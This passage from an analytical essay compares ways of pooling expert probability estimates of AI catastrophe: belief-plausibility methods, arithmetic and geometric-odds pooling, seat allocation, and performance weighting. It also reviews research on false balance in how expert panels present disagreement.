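The camp medians from the eight-week AI study, 20% and 0.12%, can serve as an example if we treat each camp as a school whose members all gave the median answer. Ha-Duong first converts the probabilities into beliefs. He assumes that people asked for a probability answer as if they had to bet, splitting any undecided belief equally among the outcomes it covers. He then works back to the least committed state of mind that would produce the answer. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives a probability p below one half has 2p of their belief undecided and the rest firmly on "no".

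| | Firmly "no catastrophe" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists (20%) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Optimists (0.12%) | 0.9976 | 0.0024 |
| Union | 0.6 × 0.9976 = 0.5986 | 0.4014 |

The belief in catastrophe is zero, because neither camp is firmly committed to it, and the plausibility is about 40%. Both figures stay the same whether one optimist gives the 0.12% answer or 90 do, but a plain average would drop from about 10% to well under 1% with 90 optimists and one pessimist.

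When an outcome is unlikely, though, the most worried camp effectively determines the union's result. The union's plausibility is almost exactly the pessimists' own, because the optimists' confidence cannot reduce it. If an official asks for a betting probability, splitting the undecided part equally gives 20.07%, slightly higher than the pessimists' estimate.

### The results for climate sensitivity

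Ha-Duong's own results show what the method gains and what it costs. In the table, a range runs from belief to plausibility.

| Method | Below 1.5°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the probabilities | 23% | 65% | 11% |
| Average after conversion to beliefs | 7–69% | 27–93% | 0–45% |
| Four schools, after conversion | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–61% |
| Four schools, using plain probabilities | 79–100% | 0–16% | 0–6% |

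His preferred version, in the third row, alerts readers to the possibility of high sensitivity, which the average puts at only 11%. But it also treats everything below 4.5°C as completely plausible and supports no particular conclusion. A government that paid for 16 long interviews might think it had learned very little from them.

The method goes badly wrong in the last row. Plain probabilities leave nothing undecided, so experts who spread their probabilities over several outcomes seem to contradict one another even when they broadly agree. The three larger schools almost cancel one another out, and the lone dissenter's school dominates the result. Ha-Duong concludes that the method suits panels whose organisers ask for looser judgments from the start. Nearly all published figures on AI catastrophe are plain probabilities, so anyone applying the method to them would depend on his conversion.

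The cautious rule guards against double counting, but it also lets a school's most confident member rule out an outcome for the whole school, which matters for AI. In the group of eight climate scientists, six saw some chance that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C, but the group's plausibility for that outcome fell to almost zero because the other two saw none.

Similarly, if the AI pessimists' actual estimates were used instead of the median, the least worried pessimist, at 2.4%, would pull the camp's plausibility of catastrophe down from 40% to about 5%. The result would still depend on who is in each camp, though no longer on how many people are. An organiser who mistook a moderate optimist for a pessimist could change the result greatly by adding that one person.

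### CSET's version for AI risk

Lohn, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes using belief and plausibility for AI risk. Policymakers would ask each expert for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The share that neither answer accounts for is ignorance.

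Lohn shows that camps whose probabilities differ 250-fold might hold exactly the same belief in catastrophe. In his illustration, both camps assign 0.0005 to catastrophe. The optimists assign 0.4995 to "no catastrophe" and the remaining 0.5 to ignorance, while the pessimists assign only 0.0015 to "no catastrophe" and the remaining 0.998 to ignorance. The camps would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. No published survey has yet asked experts for these numbers, so we don't know whether the real camps differ in this way. The pessimists in the eight-week study did offer positive reasons to expect catastrophe, and Lohn thinks their belief in it was probably higher than the optimists'.

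He shares Ha-Duong's vocabulary but combines experts' opinions differently. He uses rules that add evidence together when the experts are independent, and logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average, when they have read the same material. He doesn't sort experts into schools or propose a union.

The rule for combining experts' answers can matter more than the answers themselves. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest. His rules for independent experts give a combined belief of 32%, because each expert's support adds to the other's. Ha-Duong's union would give 3%, because it keeps only the support that both provide. The plausibility is 100% either way. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and says the main purpose is to describe risk better rather than to measure it more accurately.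 That is easier if the organiser publishes each expert's answers without combining them.

### When someone needs one number

Officials sometimes have to act on a probability, and whether separate figures for each camp are enough depends on the decision. A safeguard that cut the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth would have an expected benefit of $1 trillion multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. That is $1.2 billion on the optimists' figure and $200 billion on the pessimists'.

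If the safeguard costs $1 billion, both camps' figures justify it, and if it costs $300 billion, neither does. The official needs no combined number in either case. At $50 billion, the safeguard is worth buying only if the risk is above 5%, and the camps' figures fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The official still doesn't need an exact probability, but must decide whether the risk is above 5%, and reporting the camps apart cannot settle that.

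Defenders of separate reporting would say that this choice belongs to the official, who answers to the public for it. An organiser who averages makes the same choice less visibly. One of the two earlier ten-member panels has an average above 5% and the other below it, so whether to spend $50 billion would have depended on who was invited. But an official may know far less than the panel about which camp argues better, and may be under pressure to prefer the cheaper answer. Ha-Duong expects policymakers who receive conflicting opinions to focus on those that suit them.

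Other readers may average the two camps' estimates themselves. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and Bosetti, 2019) discusses a similar problem with emissions scenarios published without probabilities. People tend to pick out a few or treat them all as equally likely. A newspaper given "20%" and "0.12%" might well report 10%, which gives each camp half the weight. The organiser can discourage this by printing the answer for several weights, along with the reasons someone might choose each. Readers who want a single number can then see what they must assume to get it.

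### Deciding who counts as a school

Separate reporting also needs someone to draw the boundaries between camps. Ha-Duong grouped the climate scientists by the shape of their answers, a method he admits was makeshift. When he merged the first two groups, the plausibility of sensitivity above 4.5°C fell from 61% to 15%, even though no expert had changed an answer. It fell because experts in separate schools widen the range of plausible outcomes, while the cautious rule makes experts in the same school narrow it.

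He suggests better ways to identify schools of thought, such as tracing who publishes with whom, studying interview transcripts, or asking the experts how their own field divides. In AI risk, these methods might sort experts differently. Researchers who write papers together can hold different views on catastrophe, and even the pessimists in the eight-week study were hardly a single camp.

A fringe group also has a lot to gain by calling itself a school, especially under the union rule. The lone climate dissenter counted as a school, and that person's certainty was enough to raise the plausibility of a sensitivity below 1.5°C to 100%. A school can also gain by splitting. If one school gives catastrophe a plausibility of 10%, it contributes only 10%, but if its members register as ten schools with the same view, the union rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

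Most of this trouble comes from taking the union of the camps' answers, not from reporting them separately. If the organiser publishes the answers without combining them, a fringe group adds one row to a table and everyone else's figures stay the same. The group could still attract more attention than it deserves, so the organiser needs some test for admission. The organiser could require, as seismic engineers do, that an interpretation survive expert challenge. Another test is whether experts outside the group recognise its view as a serious rival explanation, though members of an established camp may be slow to do so.

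The organiser can also print the size of each camp beside its estimate. Keith objected to using headcounts as probabilities, but a reader who learns that one scientist in 16 held a view can consider that without giving the view a weight of exactly one sixteenth. For AI risk, the camp sizes should come from a survey of the field, not from the panel.

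## What pooling does when one camp greatly outnumbers the other

A reader who knows each camp's estimate and size can still combine the estimates in several ways. When one camp is small, the choice of formula can change the combined estimate tenfold.

### Three formulas and twenty seats

The example here is a panel of 20 on which every optimist says 0.12% and every pessimist says 20%. Those were the camps' final medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study. Answers vary within real camps, but identical answers make it easy to see how each formula works.

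The arithmetic mean is the plain average used so far, the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of members. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If the number of members is even, any value between the two middle answers counts as a median, and people usually take the halfway point.

The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% to odds of about 1 to 832. Multiply the odds of all n members together, take the nth root and call the result G. Then convert back:

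pooled probability = G / (1 + G)

This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, so people also call it averaging log odds.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 optimists, 2 pessimists | 2.1% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| 10 optimists, 10 pessimists | 10.1% | Any value from 0.12% to 20% | 1.7% |
| 2 optimists, 18 pessimists | 18.0% | 20% | 12.8% |

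From the first panel, a minister could hear that the risk is 1 in 47, 1 in 833 or 1 in 489.

Replacing one optimist with a pessimist always adds about one percentage point to the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric formula, the same replacement multiplies the pooled odds by about 1.3, so each replacement adds more percentage points than the one before. The first two pessimists raise the result from 0.12% to 0.20%, and the last two raise it from 12.8% to 20%.

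The median stays at 0.12% until the pessimists have half the seats. On the evenly split panel, a 21st member would decide whether the median was 0.12% or 20%. Moderates can have just as much influence. If two people who say 5% replaced one optimist and one pessimist on that panel, the median would be 5%.

The formulas also differ in how much a camp's exact figure matters. Suppose all 18 optimists on the first panel said one in a million instead of 0.12%. The arithmetic mean would fall only from 2.1% to 2.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 0.20% to about 1 in 290,000. If instead the two pessimists said 40%, the arithmetic mean would almost double, to 4.1%, while the geometric mean would rise only to 0.23%. An organiser therefore needs to take care over the pessimists' exact figure when using the arithmetic mean, and over the optimists' when using the geometric mean.

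### An answer of zero

Under the geometric formula, one member of the 20-person panel can decide the result alone. An answer of zero makes the pooled risk zero, because the formula multiplies the members' odds together. An answer of 100% makes it 100%, and the result is undefined if the panel has both. In the arithmetic mean, changing one optimist's answer from 0.12% to zero lowers the result by 0.006 of a percentage point.

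People do give such answers. Seven forecasts of AI-caused extinction in the 2022 tournament were exactly zero.

An organiser could drop the zeros, but this removes the most confident optimists and raises the result. Replacing each zero with a very small number keeps them in, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Suppose one optimist on the panel of 18 optimists and two pessimists says zero. If the organiser records this as one in a million, the geometric result is 0.14%. At one in a billion it is 0.10%, and at one in a trillion 0.07%. The last two figures are lower than all 19 other members' answers. The organiser can avoid this by asking anyone who says zero whether they would accept a bet at a trillion to one.

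### Arguments over the formula

One advantage of the geometric formula is that new evidence changes the result equally whether it is applied before or after pooling. Suppose everyone on the evenly split panel learns something that doubles their estimated odds of catastrophe. The geometric result is about 3.4% whether the organiser doubles the old pooled odds or pools the members' new answers. With the arithmetic mean, doubling the old pooled odds gives 18.3%, while pooling the new answers gives 16.8%.

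*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric formula gives each event 32.5%, so the three add up to only 97.5%. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third. The organiser could scale the geometric results up to 100%, but then the figure for one event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

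The essay also describes a case in which the arithmetic mean is clearly right, where one expert has a sound model, the others add nothing useful, and you have no idea who is who. Each expert's figure then deserves a weight equal to the chance that they are the one to trust, which is the same for every expert. An unreliable expert on a panel of 20 can shift the arithmetic mean by at most five percentage points, but can shift an average of log odds without limit.

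A commenter on the essay offered a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and the tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent buy. The geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter replied with a case that has the same ten estimates, this time of the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people work out how rarely a sequence of that length would occur by chance, and the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. Here the lone high estimate is the good one. An organiser can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies.

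Commenters also pointed to results from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where averaging log odds and taking the median have both beaten the arithmetic mean on yes-or-no questions. These results are useful evidence for ordinary forecasts but weak evidence for forecasts of catastrophes, because forecasts of 0.2% and 2% get almost the same score if the event doesn't happen. It would take a great many such questions to show which forecast is more accurate.

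Any formula that gives a result between the highest and lowest estimates can also be wrong. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence favours "no" by three to one, so together they favour it by nine to one, and the right estimate is 10%. If 18 optimists had 18 independent reasons for confidence, the pooled risk might likewise belong well below 0.12%. If they relied on the same few arguments, their agreement wouldn't justify going that low.

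Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, concluded that no single process for combining experts' views is always best. The arithmetic mean is easier to defend when two camps have rival pictures of how the world works, because an official can read each camp's weight as the chance that its picture is roughly right. The geometric formula makes more sense when extreme answers come from people who know more. In one commenter's simulation of experts who had each seen a different amount of the same evidence, averaging log odds did better. The optimists in the eight-week study had spent longer on the project than the pessimists, but their low estimates dated from before it began, so the extra hours cannot explain those estimates.

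### Separating seats from weights

As with the ten-member panels earlier, an organiser who uses the arithmetic mean can seat the camps equally and still weight them by their share of the field. Let w be the pessimists' share. The pooled figure is then

w × (pessimists' mean) + (1 − w) × (optimists' mean)

With w at 10%, the balanced panel of 20 gives 2.1%, the same as the proportional panel.

The two panels would give the same figure only if everyone in a camp agreed. In practice the result depends partly on who happens to be invited. Suppose a panel has a pessimists and b optimists, drawn at random from their camps, and individual estimates have variance s² within each camp. The pooled figure then has variance

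s² × (w²/a + (1 − w)²/b)

The variance of the pooled estimate is 0.05s² for the proportional panel, the same as for the average of 20 people drawn from one population. It is 0.082s² for the balanced panel, about the same as for a proportional panel of 12, so the balanced panel's effective sample size is about 12. The balanced panel is less precise because it uses ten people to estimate the view of a tenth of the field, which leaves only ten for the other nine tenths.

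The result reverses if pessimists disagree much more among themselves. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 percentage points among pessimists and 0.5 among optimists, close to the final spreads in the eight-week study. The variance of the proportional panel is

0.1² × 15²/2 + 0.9² × 0.5²/18 = 1.136

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 1.07 points, about half the 2.1% estimate. Almost all of this error comes from having only two pessimists. The balanced panel has a standard error of 0.50 points, so it gives a better estimate of the field's average view than a panel that mirrors the field.

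A further shift of seats towards the pessimists improves it again. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best division in 1934, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) includes a short derivation. Write s_P and s_O for the two standard deviations, and let A = (w × s_P)² and B = ((1 − w) × s_O)². The task is to make A/a + B/b as small as possible while a + b stays equal to n, the number of seats. With a multiplier λ for that constraint, the quantity to minimise is

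A/a + B/b + λ(a + b − n)

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives A/a² = λ and B/b² = λ. At the best division, then, one more seat would reduce the variance equally in either camp. It follows that

a/b = √A/√B = (w × s_P) / ((1 − w) × s_O)

Each camp should get seats in proportion to its share of the field multiplied by its spread. That product is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 for the pessimists and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the optimists, so the pessimists should get 1.5/1.95, or 77%, of the seats.

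That comes to 15.4 seats, but the number of seats must be whole. *TS-Neyman* (2026) shows that an organiser can find the best whole numbers by assigning seats one at a time, each to the camp where it reduces the variance most. Adding a seat to a pessimist camp that already has k seats would reduce the variance by A/(k(k + 1)). With 15 pessimists and four optimists seated, a 16th pessimist would reduce the variance by 0.0094 and a fifth optimist by 0.0101, so the last seat goes to an optimist. The standard error is then 0.44 points. According to *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020), the exact whole-number method is equivalent to the one that assigns seats in the US Congress to the states.

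The organiser needs to know the spreads before choosing the members, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* stresses that someone must estimate them. The paper also shows that proportional seats are best under a criterion that requires no information about spreads, which is a good reason to use proportional seats for a first survey. The figures from the eight-week study come from only 11 people per camp, whom the study's organisers chose for their views.

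The best division of seats also depends on the pooling formula. The optimists' estimates in that study varied more than the pessimists' on a logarithmic scale, so an organiser who wanted the geometric mean of odds for a field with 10% pessimists would give optimists 19 of the 20 seats.

This precision applies only to the estimate of the field's average opinion. A standard error of 0.44 points doesn't mean that the true risk is probably within a point of the estimate, because everyone in the field may share a mistake. The standard error also assumes that the pessimists' share is exactly 10%, and experts' estimates don't divide cleanly enough to establish that.

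### A line instead of a number

An organiser who doesn't know the pessimists' share can show what each possible share would imply. With the example's figures, the arithmetic mean in per cent is

0.12 + 19.88w

The pooled probability rises in a straight line from 0.12% if the field has no pessimists to 20% if it has only pessimists. Each ten points of share add about two points of probability, so a reader who thinks pessimists make up 30% of the field would get 6.1%. If the true share is 20% and the organiser assumes 10%, the result is two points too low, an error more than four times the standard error with the best division of seats.

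The line can also help an official decide whether to buy the $50 billion safeguard described earlier, which is worth buying only if the risk is above 5%. The line crosses 5% when the pessimists have 24.5% of the weight, so the official can ask whether they deserve about a quarter of it. That is easier to argue about than whether the risk is 4% or 6%. The required share depends on the formula. To push the result above 5%, the pessimists need more than half the weight with the median and 71% with the geometric mean of odds.

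Publishing the line would be better than publishing one figure, but the line needs a band around it that widens to the right, because the camps' estimates at each end are uncertain. With ten members per camp and the spreads above, the standard error is 0.5 points at a share of 10%, 2.4 points at 50% and 4.7 points at 100%. The line also depends on which average represents each camp. Using the final means from the eight-week study (23.8% and 0.46%) instead of the medians raises the result at a 10% share from 2.1% to 2.8%.

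The pessimists' share and each camp's estimate must also be based on the same definition of a pessimist. Suppose eight of ten experts say 0.12%, one says 5% and one says 20%, for an average of 2.6%. If a pessimist is anyone at 10% or above, there is one pessimist, and the pooled figure is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.66, or 2.6%. If the cut-off is 5%, there are two pessimists with a mean of 12.5%, and the pooled figure is 0.2 × 12.5 + 0.8 × 0.12, again 2.6%. The cut-off makes no difference as long as the organiser recalculates each camp's mean. But an organiser who combined the 20% share from the second definition with the 20% estimate from the first would get 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.12, or 4.1%. Anyone who combines the medians from the eight-week study with camp sizes from a survey of machine-learning authors risks the same mistake.

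### Weighting by track record

The weight w doesn't have to be a headcount. An organiser could instead give more weight to experts who have made good forecasts before.

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed 45 expert panels, nearly all of which used a method of this kind, called the classical model. They distinguish it from a "census", which surveys the views in an expert community, and from "political consensus", which gives stakeholder groups equal numbers of experts with equal weight. They aim for "rational consensus", in which everyone accepts a method for combining the answers before knowing the result.

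In the classical model, experts answer seed questions as well as the questions the panel is about. Seed questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which she should think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value. If her probabilities are accurate, then of the true values for 20 questions, about one should fall below her low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above her high figure.

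Her calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as she did. If the counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, the score is about 0.62. If they are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so that half the true values fall outside her ranges, it is about 0.0001. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving very wide ones. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. Calibration scores vary much more than the scores for narrowness, so they largely determine the weights.

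*Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts. For each study, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for the different ways of dividing the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke developed the method, but the data are public and the margin is large.

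However, the tests use additional seed questions rather than the questions the panels were convened to answer. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, a true test on fresh outcomes is rarely possible. Cooke and Goossens say the key issue is whether performance on the seed questions is relevant to the real ones, and they cite evidence that skill at general-knowledge questions does not predict skill in an expert's own field. An AI risk panel has to ask whether people who forecast test scores well are also better at forecasting catastrophe.

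The short-range questions in the 2022 tournament give some evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the accuracy results from September 2025, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
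| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both expected too much progress on climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

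Overall, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times that gap. On short-range questions, pooling many people's forecasts therefore helped far more than picking the right kind of expert.

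The organisers also compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates of several long-term dangers and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. If this held on an AI panel, weighting experts by performance would shift influence from poor forecasters to good ones within each camp but, on average, leave each camp's total weight in proportion to its seats. On a small panel, the result could still vary widely. The classical model sometimes gives all the weight to one expert, and the pooled risk would then be 20% or 0.12%, depending on that expert's camp.

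The experts did better on the AI questions, which some might consider the only relevant ones. But the four AI results are not independent, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models could explain all of them. An organiser who started with equal trust in the two groups and treated the results as independent would multiply the ratios of the probabilities in the table. This would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 and give them more than 98% of the weight, but it would count much the same surprise several times.

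Other forecasts from the same period suggest that superforecasters were slow to adjust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. In the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, while superforecasters' were still too low. This is good reason to trust the researchers more about the speed of AI, but it supports their view of catastrophe only as far as the risk depends on speed. In the eight-week study, the camps also disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

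A good record can also be misleading when the event is rare. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who predicts every year that humanity will survive has a perfect record so far, even if they have no ability to foresee an extinction.

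More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answers may show whether people who forecast accurately over eight years hold different views on extinction from those who forecast accurately over three. When relevant seed questions are unavailable, Cooke and Goossens advise analysts to fall back on a census or political consensus. For an AI panel, a census means weighting the camps by their share of the field, and political consensus means weighting them equally.

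## The false-balance objection

An organiser who seats the camps equally can still weight their views by each camp's share of the field, but a busy minister may never look at the weights. A minister who sees ten pessimists facing ten optimists may conclude that experts are evenly divided. Critics of news coverage use the term "false balance" for presenting two sides as equals when expert opinion or evidence strongly favours one.

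Suppose one expert in ten is a pessimist and the rest are optimists. Two experts picked at random from the field will be in the same camp 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Two picked at random from a panel of ten optimists and ten pessimists will be in the same camp only 47% of the time. Anyone who mistakes the panel for a sample of the field will think experts disagree much more than they do.

Equal seats also give people a reason to manufacture dissent. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) describes an American petition denying that greenhouse gases from human activity are disrupting the climate. It has more than 31,000 signatures, but signing required only a bachelor's degree in science, and over 99% of the signatories had no expertise in climate science. If a panel gave each side half the seats, the petition's organisers would need only a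 few presentable speakers to fill theirs.

### Two comments beside a full count

An obvious defence is to tell people how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough. He recruited 402 Americans online and showed each of them one statement about economics, with the percentages of a standing panel of leading economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

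| Statement, in brief | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two of the economists share a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

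The chance in the last column is the sum of the squares of the three shares. Koehler asked participants to estimate this chance, to rate how much the economists agreed, and to predict how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. He combined the three answers into one measure of perceived agreement.

The comments substantially lowered perceived agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where the economists mostly agreed, but made little difference on automation and the minimum wage. People who read them were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on the first two issues to guide government policy. But the comments had no statistically significant effect on predictions about 20 further economists. Readers may have remembered the count fairly well and still perceived less consensus.

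Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments on film reviews, with about 800 participants in all. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films and estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Adding excerpts from the best and worst reviews made people distinguish less sharply between films that most critics liked and films that divided them. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two experiments and 0.59 in the other, where participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score. The largest figure may be the most relevant to panels, because a panel's audience probably pays more attention to the speakers than to a table in an annex.

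Two of the film experiments also had a group who read two moderate excerpts instead of two extreme ones. In the experiment that asked about agreement, this group perceived more agreement among the critics than people who had seen only the counts did. An AI panel represented in public by two people who both put the risk at 5% could similarly hide real disagreement.

Later experiments on police work had results similar to Koehler's. In *Not every story has two sides*, Han, Snook and Day (2024) told 254 people that experts agreed strongly or weakly about an interrogation tactic in which police play down the seriousness of a crime. Reading two opposed arguments lowered perceived consensus, especially when the true consensus was high. In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, Han, Snook and Day (2026) had 307 people read in a news report that nearly 90% of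 experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Adding three comments from each side still lowered perceived consensus and reduced support for policies based on the experts' view.

### Why later statements helped

Other researchers have had more success with weight-of-evidence statements, which tell the audience where most experts stand. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when a mainstream view appeared beside them. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. People who read a weight-of-evidence statement afterwards showed no such drop, and they scored higher on some measures of perceived consensus and belief about climate change.

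Cook and colleagues asked 714 Americans what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Before answering, four of the five groups read a mock news article that gave mainstream and contrarian scientists equal treatment. The researchers placed their statement before the contrarian material.

| What the group read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
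| The article | 63.5% |
| An explanation of false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
| A statement that 97% of climate scientists agree, then the article | 86.1% |
| The statement and the explanation, then the article | 83.9% |

The article alone lowered the estimate by about five points, a barely statistically significant difference, and did not significantly change participants' own views about climate change. The statement raised the estimate by much more than the article lowered it.

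These results conflict less with Koehler's than they seem to. His experiments show that a count does not cancel the effect of opposed comments, but because he gave everyone the count, they can't show how much worse people would have done without it. In the climate studies, some groups did not get the statement, so its benefit could be measured. Even there, people who had just read "97%" gave an average of 86%. The article may account for some of that gap, but nobody read the statement without the article, so the experiment can't show how much.

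The form of the information may matter too, because readers who are told that nearly all experts agree don't have to work that out from a table. Koehler mentions earlier research in which numbers worked better beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. Timing is a less likely explanation, because the statement helped whether it came before or after the contrarian material. In Koehler's economics experiment, too, perceived agreement was much the same whether the table or the comments came first.

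Koehler suggests several reasons why opposed comments have this effect. People may fail to discount a comment even when they know it was picked for being unusual. Hearing two sides may lead them to start from an even split and adjust too little, or the conflict itself may make them unsure. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a replication of the classic work on starting from an even split, found clear support for that tendency in a question about the weather, mixed support in one about sport and none in one about business.

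Advance warnings have worked less consistently than statements. An explanation of false balance brought estimates back to normal in Cook and colleagues' experiment, but a warning had minimal effect in the 2026 study of lie detection.

### Counting guests on a stage

If equal numbers mislead an audience, proportional seating should help. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 887 participants, mostly German university students. Participants learned about a fictitious disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion. In some versions three defenders of the vaccine faced three opponents, and in others five defenders faced one.

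The discussion made students less willing to be vaccinated, and the researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the opponents reduced the damage. About four in five students recalled exactly how many guests were on each side. Only one guest per side spoke in the first two experiments, but the result was the same in the third, where every guest spoke and the total number of arguments stayed fixed. A good reply to the opponents' arguments helped, and a warning about false balance helped slightly.

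This result is a problem for supporters of proportional panels, who would expect a 5:1 split to do less harm than 3:3. It also weakens the complaint against equal seats, because the harm seems to have come from what the opponents argued rather than how many of them there were. However, the experiments measured students' own attitudes, not their perceptions of how much experts agreed, which equal numbers might still have distorted.

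Equal seats can also make a panel more convincing when its members agree. *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive* describes an experiment in which people read that either nine or six of ten legislators had voted for an optional part of the Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law. Readers who knew that half of the legislators were Republicans and half Democrats viewed the law more favourably when nine had voted yes than when six had. The size of the majority made no difference to readers who knew nothing about the group. Similarly, both camps in the eight-week AI study expected very capable AI by 2100, and a minister could reasonably give that more weight than the same forecast from a panel of pessimists.

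### Whether AI risk has a consensus to distort

The objection is strongest where experts mostly agree, as they do about human-caused warming. They have not reached similar agreement on the chance of an AI catastrophe. If a pessimist is someone who puts that chance at 10% or more, between 38% and 51% of the machine-learning authors surveyed in 2023 were pessimists, so a panel with equal seats would roughly match the split among them. Their disagreement looks more like the one over the minimum wage in Koehler's study, where opposed comments made little difference to what readers thought.

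Some narrower claims come closer to a consensus. Few of those authors were confident either that AI would end in disaster or that it would not. A debate between someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 99% would therefore present two rare opinions as the two sides and leave out the median author, at 5%. A panel that gave half its time to people who think very capable AI impossible this century would likewise misrepresent both camps in the eight-week study. (That study had only 22 participants, so it is weak evidence about the whole field.)

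An optimist could reply that false balance is about evidence as well as opinion, and that a baseless fear shouldn't get half the seats even if half the field shares it. A pessimist could say the same about baseless confidence. Counting experts can't settle this dispute, which is why seismic panels have experts challenge each interpretation instead.

Both sides complain about how AI risk studies represent opinion. *Scientific American* reported Tim van Erven's objections to the AI Impacts survey under a headline accusing the survey of exaggerating apocalyptic risks, though his own complaint was about vague questions. People who think pessimists are overrepresented can also point to the large share of LEAP members with ties to effective altruism. On the other side, some critics of the 2022 tournament thought none of its participants could make the case for AI risk well. On that view, the tournament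 had plenty of capable optimists but no adequate pessimists, however many people gave high estimates.

Which complaint is fair depends partly on the comparison group. The equal split in the eight-week study probably gave pessimists more seats than a panel that mirrored superforecasters would have, but fewer than one that mirrored safety researchers.

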